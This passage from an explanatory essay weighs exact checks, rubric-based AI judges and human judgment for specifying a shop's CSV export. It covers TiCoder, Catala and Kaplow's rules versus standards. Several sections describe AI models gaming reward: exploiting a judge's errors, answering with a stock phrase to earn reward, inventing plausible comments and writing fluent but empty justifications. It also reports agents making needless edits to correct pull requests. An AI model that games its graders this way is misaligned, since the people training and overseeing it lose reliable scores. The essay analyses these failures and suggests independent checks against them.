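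The wording of the question can also bias the judgment. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that had nothing wrong with them, with 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code needlessly in 64% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 edited it needlessly in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. Using a stronger model therefore did not prevent the problem. When the same agents had an exact checker that reported no violations, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. A request to "fix" something implies that something is wrong, and reviewers of AI-written code often use this kind of instruction, although five pull requests are a small sample.

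People may be better than models at noticing some kinds of fault. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had investigating agents and engineers examine 286 suspicious tasks, with five engineers on each. The types of fault the agents reported overlapped with the engineers' in 74% of cases, but the engineers found more. They named tests that cover too little as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. To notice that a test is missing, a reviewer has to think of something that isn't written down, which is also the main difficulty with unstated requirements.

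### Training a model against a judge

AI developers can use a judge's score to grade solutions and also as a reward in training. The model being trained writes several solutions to a task, and the judge scores each one. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats for many thousands of tasks.

A reward based only on tests does not train a model to write readable code or follow conventions. Zhong and colleagues suggest using their 30 checks as an additional reward. Having a language model grade code against a rubric could extend the reward to qualities that no linter can measure.

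But training can also teach the model to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the example with 100 patches, the judge wrongly accepted four. If those four have something in common, such as a confident explanation of a function that doesn't work, the model will learn to write more patches like them, because they earn the same reward as good work. After enough training, the judge may be wrong far more often than it was on the patches the developers used to measure its accuracy.

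Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect in 2022 on ordinary text tasks. They used one large scoring model in place of human judgment and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then selected or trained for answers that the smaller models scored highly. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the large model's score followed a simple curve:

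> R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how much the selected answers differ from what the original model would typically write, and α and β are constants that depend on the scoring model. For small d, the score improves at a rate of about α. The term with β grows with the square of d, so the score peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α / β. Larger imitations gave better results, so a better judge allows more useful training before the score declines.

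A judge can also fail more abruptly. In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues described a training run in which a model learned to reply with little more than a stock opening phrase because the judge kept marking such replies correct.

Code gives a model subtler ways to exploit a judge. The last criterion in the rubric for the CSV export is that comments should explain only what the code doesn't. A model could learn to add comments that begin "This is necessary because" and give a plausible reason. The judge can see the reason, but may need to know the shop's history to check whether it is true. An invented reason is worse than no comment, because the next programmer may keep useless code for years to be safe.

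Exact checks have the same weakness. For example, commit messages can pass Django's check by starting with "Fixed". But an exact check's mistakes are easier to predict, because anyone can read the checking program, while nobody can read a language model to find out which patches it will wrongly accept.

FrontierCode tests its rubrics before use by trying to cheat them, which removes the obvious loopholes. A model in training tries many more solutions than people could, and continues after this testing ends, so developers who train on a rubric also need judgments that play no part in the training. For example, every few weeks they could ask maintainers to review 50 new patches without seeing the rubric scores. If the scores have risen but the maintainers accept no more patches than before, the model has been learning how to get higher scores instead of how to write better patches.

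## Where a specification hands a decision to judgment

A maintainer or a model that has to judge a whole patch can make mistakes in many places. A formal specification can reduce what they have to judge by settling the cases that somebody has already decided and, for the rest, stating who decides, when, and within what limits.

### Six ways to leave a decision open

The table gives an example of each from the CSV export. In every case, a machine still has something to check.

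| What the specification does | Example | What a machine can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Allows several outcomes | An order dated February 31 appears with a blank date and a warning, or its number appears on a list of omitted orders | The export does one or the other and never invents a date |
| Names a condition for somebody else to decide | A replacement appears under the original purchase if a clerk has linked the two | The clerk's answer exists and the export follows it |
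| Returns "undecided" | A shipped order with a total of zero goes on a review list | Every order is in the file or on the list |
| Asks the user | Before writing the code, the agent asks which total to show after a partial refund | The finished code shows the total the user chose |
| Requires approval | The file for a closed account waits for the shop owner | No such file goes out without a recorded approval |
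| Allows an appeal | A customer reports a missing order, and a clerk can overrule the export | The next file contains the correction |

Allowing several outcomes takes the least effort, because nobody has to make the decision. It is safer than leaving the case out of the specification, which would permit any behavior. But it suits only cases where the team would accept any of those outcomes. For example, an accountant's program that imports the file may handle a blank date but crash on a missing order.

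Catala, a programming language for turning statutes into code, has a built-in way to leave a case undecided. Its rules, like most statutes, state a general rule and then list exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If no exception applies but the general rule's condition holds, it returns the general result. It reports a conflict if two exceptions produce results, and a gap if neither the exceptions nor the general rule applies.

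Suppose the shop's general rule is to list every order, with one exception that leaves out canceled orders and another that lists replaced orders at the price the customer paid. If a clerk marks an order as both canceled and replaced, both exceptions apply. An ordinary program would probably apply whichever one the programmer wrote first, but Catala would report the conflict so that somebody could resolve it.

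A team that uses "undecided" also needs to limit it. Otherwise an agent could satisfy the specification by putting every order on the review list.

Requiring a person's approval suits actions that nobody can undo, such as sending out a former customer's data. It works only if requests are rare, because people who review requests all day tend to approve nearly all of them.

An appeal helps when only the customer could tell that a case was doubtful, as with the canceled order for the broken lamp. Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, argues that we can never be sure a formalization of the law is right, so people should be able to appeal an automated decision, and courts or others with the authority should be able to overrule it. Sileno calls the places where this can happen "intervention points".

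For this to work, customers have to be able to notice the mistake, so the download page should list the orders the export left out, with the reasons. A clerk needs the power to correct the file. The programmer has to hear about the mistake, or the next customer with a broken lamp will have the same trouble.

### Checking the form of a legal argument

Naming a condition is useful only if somebody is responsible for deciding it. The contract for Wiles's robot guard dog allowed the taser under a `condition` that nobody had defined. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a better arrangement for legal arguments. One of their examples comes from American constitutional law, under which Congress may regulate an activity that has a substantial effect on commerce between the states. To decide whether it has, they use five questions drawn from *United States v. Lopez* (1995) and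 later cases:

1. Is the activity economic in nature?
2. Does the law tie the conduct it regulates to movement between states?
3. Did Congress make explicit findings about the effect on interstate commerce?
4. Is the causal link between the activity and that commerce too weak?
5. Does the law concern an area traditionally left to the states?

A language model translates the test into a formal language based on Catala and answers the questions. Each answer must be "supports", "opposes" or "neutral", with a written justification. A small program called the kernel, which contains no language model, then checks the argument. It rejects any argument that skips a question or takes them out of order. It also rejects some inconsistent combinations. For instance, if the answer to question 2 is "supports", the case belongs in a different legal category and should not have reached these five questions.

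The kernel can't verify whether an activity is economic in nature. That finding comes from the model, and a lawyer may dispute it. The guarantee is stronger where the law leaves nothing to judgment. For example, the kernel can verify the date on which a one-month period counted from January 31 ends under German law, which is the last day of February or, if that day is a weekend or holiday, the next working day.

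The same division of labor would help with the broken lamp. When a clerk cancels an order and sends a replacement, the shop's software could save the record only after the clerk enters whether the customer paid, whether the shop kept the money, and which shipment replaced the goods. The export would then use those answers to determine what to show. A clerk could still enter a wrong answer, but the export would no longer treat the word "canceled" as a sign that no purchase took place.

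Heydari and Leowald have not yet compared their design with other legal AI systems. They also acknowledge that the model may translate the law wrongly, and the kernel would then verify the wrong rule. Tests based on worked examples from legal commentaries should catch some of these errors.

Their claim about training is harder to accept. They want to use the kernel's verdicts as a reward, which they call a perfect signal, and they argue that a model can't game it because the kernel never rewards anything it can't certify. That is nearly right for the date of a deadline. But for the *Lopez* questions, the kernel certifies only the form of the answers, so a model could learn to write five fluent justifications that have little to do with the facts and get the same reward as a careful model.

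### Asking the user to rule on examples

People find it hard to list their expectations, but they can often say whether a particular result is right. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two American universities, makes use of this. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the procedure:

1. A language model writes a number of candidate programs for the user's request, and a number of tests.
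2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly. The user answers that a correct program should pass the test, that it should fail, or that the case is undefined.
4. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, then picks another test.

If p candidates pass a test and f candidates fail it, the test's score is:

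> score = min(p, f) / max(p, f)

Suppose a model has written eight versions of the export, and an $80 order has had a $30 refund. Four versions show a total of $50 and the other four show $80. A test that expects $50 scores 4/4, or 1, because either answer from the user removes four versions. A test that seven versions pass and one fails scores only 1/7, since the answer may well remove just one. If all eight pass, the score is 0 and asking the user would waste their time.

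TiCoder supplies the question, so the user doesn't have to think of it. In Lahiri's example, a user requests the elements that two lists share, and TiCoder prompts the user to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who says no has decided that each shared element should appear only once, and may not have considered repeats before.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea with 15 participants. Lahiri later described them as professional developers, but the study lists nine of them as academics. Each participant did three small Python tasks, each under a different condition. In each task, the participant had to find the one correct program among five.

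| | No tests | Approve or reject two tests | Supply the right output for two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% and the fall in mental load are too large to attribute to chance. The rise to 64% and the differences in time could be chance results of a small sample.

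Recognizing a right answer seems easier than producing one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a test that gave 3. Because TiCoder would then discard every correct program, they consider it essential that users can skip a question.

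The study probably makes TiCoder look slightly better than it is, because the researchers picked tests that were certain to expose one or two of the faulty programs, and a correct program was always among the five. Larger experiments have used simulated users. In Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues' *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, an early version of TiCoder raised the share of problems that OpenAI's Codex solved from 48% to 70% with one question, and to 85% with up to five. The simulated user answered from a reference solution, so it never made a mistake.

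Approving examples works for functional behavior because TiCoder compares programs by running them. If two versions of an export feature produce identical files, but one uses the project's date formatting function and the other contains its own copy, every test gives the same result on both, so TiCoder will never prompt the user to choose between them. The difference in maintainability appears only when somebody changes the code later. A tool could show the user both versions of the code, but choosing between them would require a programmer who knows the project, and even experienced engineers disagree on matters such as code comments.

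TiCoder also misses any assumption that all of its candidates share. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem by having users check a description of a single program. Fixed rules translate most of the Python code into restricted English, and a language model describes only the hardest parts, such as calls to software libraries. Because the description comes from the code, not the request, it includes choices that the user never mentioned.

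Reading the whole description would take too long, so a model links each part to sentences in the request and looks for mismatches. If the request says to combine A and B and the description says (A + B) / 2, the system prompts the user to say whether they want an average. The user can accept a suggested fix, keep the program as it is, or explain what they meant. Afterwards, another tool searches for inputs that violate any properties the user has approved.

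This raised the share of correct programs from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and benchmark, and outperformed TiCoder in the same experiments. Again, language models with access to the correct solution simulated most of the users. Eight real people, half of them with little programming experience, tried the methods on eight tasks, and their success rate was between those of the two simulations.

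The method takes a lot of the user's attention. With GPT-5.4, it asked the user an average of 9 questions on general programming tasks and 86 on programs that implement finance papers. About two thirds of the questions on the general tasks led to a change in the code, but most people won't answer 86 questions carefully.

Some requirements appeared in neither the request nor the code. One task was to delete certain files and record their names in a log. The benchmark's test also required the program to write the log with a particular Python module, which the request never mentioned. Yuan and colleagues count this as a failure of their method, though the test might equally be at fault. Their descriptions, like TiCoder, also leave maintainability unaddressed, since someone reading restricted English can't tell whether the next programmer will be able to follow the Python.

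### A rule for choosing

A team can go through its open questions in this order:

1. If somebody knows what a correct result looks like and a machine can recognize it, write an exact check.
2. If several results would be equally good, allow all of them.
3. If nobody has decided, but the requester could decide now by looking at an example, ask before anyone writes the code.
4. If the answer depends on facts about each case, have the program either ask for those facts or put the doubtful cases on a review list.
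5. If a wrong decision would be impossible to undo, require approval.
6. Allow an appeal wherever the program decides something about a person who could notice the mistake.

The last item applies whichever of the others the team chooses, because any of them can go wrong. The hard choice is usually between items 1 and 4. With enough effort, the shop could replace most of a clerk's decisions with rules, and it has to decide whether the effort is worthwhile.

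### Rules, standards and frequency

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the classic analysis of this choice, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow treats it as a question of costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to apply, because people have to work out what a standard requires before they act, and a court has to do so again afterwards. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

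Writing a rule takes effort once, while applying a standard takes effort every time, so rules are better suited to situations that come up often. A speed limit governs millions of trips a day, so it is worth preparing carefully. Hardly any driver will ever have to pass a burning truck, so a duty of reasonable care is enough for that case.

Kaplow also separates how detailed a legal command is from when someone decides its content, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) repeats the distinction. "Leave out canceled orders" is a simple rule, and adding six exceptions makes it a complicated one, but in both cases the shop decides before the order arrives. In the case of the broken lamp, the export's rule was too simple, and one more exception would have fixed it without anyone having to judge individual orders.

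### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the shop occasionally keeps a customer's money after canceling an order, and someone or something has to decide how each such order appears in the file.

- A clerk spends $2 worth of time on each order and gets 1% of them wrong.
- A fixed rule costs $600 to work out, program and test. It then costs nothing to apply but gets 4% of the orders wrong.
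- Each mistake costs $25 to put right.

With the clerk, an order costs 2 + 0.01 × 25, or $2.25 on average. With the rule, it costs 0.04 × 25, or $1, on top of the initial $600. For n orders, the two cost the same when:

> 600 + 1.00 × n = 2.25 × n, so n = 480

The clerk is cheaper if the shop expects fewer than 480 such orders before the rule needs rewriting. Leaving out the cost of mistakes would have put the break-even point at 300, making the rule look cheaper than it is.

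The cost of a mistake can matter more than the number of orders. If a wrong tax return costs the customer $100, then the clerk costs $3 per order and the rule costs $4 per order in mistakes alone, so the rule won't pay for itself at any number of orders. With these error rates, that happens whenever a mistake costs more than about $67.

The shop can also use the rule for some orders and the clerk for others. Suppose 90% of these orders are easy, and the rule gets only 1% of those wrong. Since its overall error rate is 4%, it must get 31% of the difficult 10% wrong. If the program sends the difficult orders to the clerk, who gets 5% of them wrong, the average cost per order falls to $0.55.

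| Number of orders | Clerk decides all | Rule decides all | Rule, with difficult orders sent to the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $225 | $700 | $655 |
| 480 | $1,080 | $1,080 | $864 |
| 2,000 | $4,500 | $2,600 | $1,700 |

The last column is calculated as if the program could recognize difficult orders at no extra cost. This is optimistic, since some of the worst cases look ordinary. But even if recognizing difficult orders added $200 to the cost of the program, the combination would still be cheapest at 2,000 orders.

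The calculation also leaves out the people who have to predict the result. An accountant who imports the file every month can read a rule, but can only guess what a clerk will decide. Kaplow counts this guesswork as part of the cost of a standard, and for a file that many people use, it could easily exceed the clerk's wages.

### Objections to relying on judgment

Two customers with identical broken lamps may receive different files because different clerks handled their orders. Judges can also be inconsistent. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on a 2026 lecture in which law professor Eric Posner described an experiment on deciding which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made legal or factual errors, while language models applied the rules consistently and without error.

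But consistency may come with rigidity. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, over about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied much less than the people's. But the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice, while people balanced the two. This is a serious drawback if a specification leaves a case open so that somebody can weigh a rule against its purpose. A judge who would fine the passenger for nodding off in the station adds little to the rule. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, and newer ones may do better.

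Courts reduce inconsistency by following earlier decisions, and the shop could do the same. Heydari and Leowald use the rule against vehicles in the park to explain the philosopher John Horty's theory of precedent. Suppose a court has banned a moped because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. The court has now ranked danger above recreation, so it must also ban a motor scooter that is just as dangerous. A child's tricycle presents no danger, so the court can't ban it on that ground. Whether to ban an ambulance remains open, because it involves a consideration that no court has weighed.

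If clerks record their reasons as well as their decisions, later clerks can follow them in the same way. Heydari and Leowald expect the open part of the law to shrink as precedents accumulate. That should hold for a shop that keeps selling lamps, but a shop that keeps adding new offerings, such as gift cards and subscriptions, will get new questions as fast as it answers the old ones.

Judgment is also slow, and a customer who wants a file now will not wait until Monday for a clerk. In most cases the export can immediately deliver everything that needs no review, list the orders still under review, and offer a corrected file later. When the whole file depends on the answer, as with a closed account, asking the owner delays all of it, and the owner should decide whether that delay is acceptable.

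A stronger objection is that judgment is hard to audit. Anyone can read a rule, but a judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Posner makes this point about language models, which produce plausible legal arguments that may have played no part in the decision, and it is often true of people too. It is better to test the decisions than to ask for longer explanations, which won't help much. For example, the shop can give the judge the same order twice with a different customer's name, or have a second clerk decide a sample without seeing the first clerk's answers. The shop should therefore keep a record of each question, the facts available at the time, and the answer.

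A fixed rule is also predictable, even when it is wrong. For the accountant whose program relies on canceled orders staying out of the file, that is reason enough to keep an imperfect rule. The shop can still correct a single file on appeal and announce a change to the rule before making it. The argument is weaker for people who don't know the rule. It didn't help the customer with the broken lamp that the export would have made the same mistake for everybody.

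Finally, cheap language models change the cost of leaving decisions to judgment. The American Arbitration Association already has a system for AI-driven arbitration, and Posner mentioned a federal judge who had asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. If a model can decide such questions for a few cents, Kaplow's reason for writing rules in advance looks weaker.

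Adding a model to the invented example shows how much weaker. The model costs 5 cents per order, plus $200 to write its instructions and test it on orders that a clerk has already decided. If it gets 3% of the orders wrong, the average cost is $0.05 + $0.75, or $0.80 per order, and the model is cheaper than the fixed rule at any volume. If it gets 5% wrong, the cost is $1.30 per order, and the rule is cheaper after about 1,330 orders. Even if the model were free to run, the rule would be cheaper after 1,600. At these prices, the choice between the model and the rule depends mostly on the model's error rate. People have to measure that rate, and their work has not become cheaper. They also have to measure it again whenever the model or the shop's business changes.

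### The CSV request, sorted

The expectations behind the CSV export now fall into three groups. Dang and colleagues asked of SWE-CC whether anybody had written down what failure would look like, and the same question can separate judgment from the rest here.

| Expectation | Kind | How to decide it | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row for each of the customer's purchases and nobody else's | Exact check | Compare the file with the database | The definition of "purchase" no longer fits the business |
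| Order numbers, dates and totals survive | Exact check | Read the file back with a standard parser | The database itself is wrong |
| The export leaves the orders unchanged | Exact check | Compare the order records before and after | The export changes something outside those records |
| The file opens properly in the customer's spreadsheet program | Approximate check | Open it in three common programs | The customer uses a fourth, or other regional settings |
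| No order note runs as a formula | Approximate check | Look for notes that start with an equals sign | A plus sign can start a formula too |
| The customer doesn't wait too long | Approximate check | Measure waiting times under a stated load | Real customers have more orders than the test customers |
| New code uses the project's date formatting | Approximate check | Search for a call to the function | The code calls the function and ignores the result |
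| The right total appears after a partial refund | Judgment | Ask the shop owner before writing the code | The owner thinks only of tax returns |
| Only suitable people export a closed account | Judgment | The owner approves each file | The owner approves without looking |
| Free replacements appear sensibly | Judgment | A clerk decides from a review list | Some replacements never reach the list |
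| Customers find the button and understand the headings | Judgment | Watch customers who have never exported | The volunteers differ from the real customers |
| The next programmer can follow the code | Judgment | A maintainer reads it | The maintainer already knows the code too well |

Some of these decisions will move from judgment to exact rules. Once the owner has said that the export should show the amount after a refund, a single test can check it. The same may happen with free replacements when records show that the clerks treat nearly all of them alike. Readability will probably remain a matter of judgment, because each change brings new code that nobody has read.

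An exact check can also turn back into a question for judgment, as the row count would if the shop started renting out lamps.
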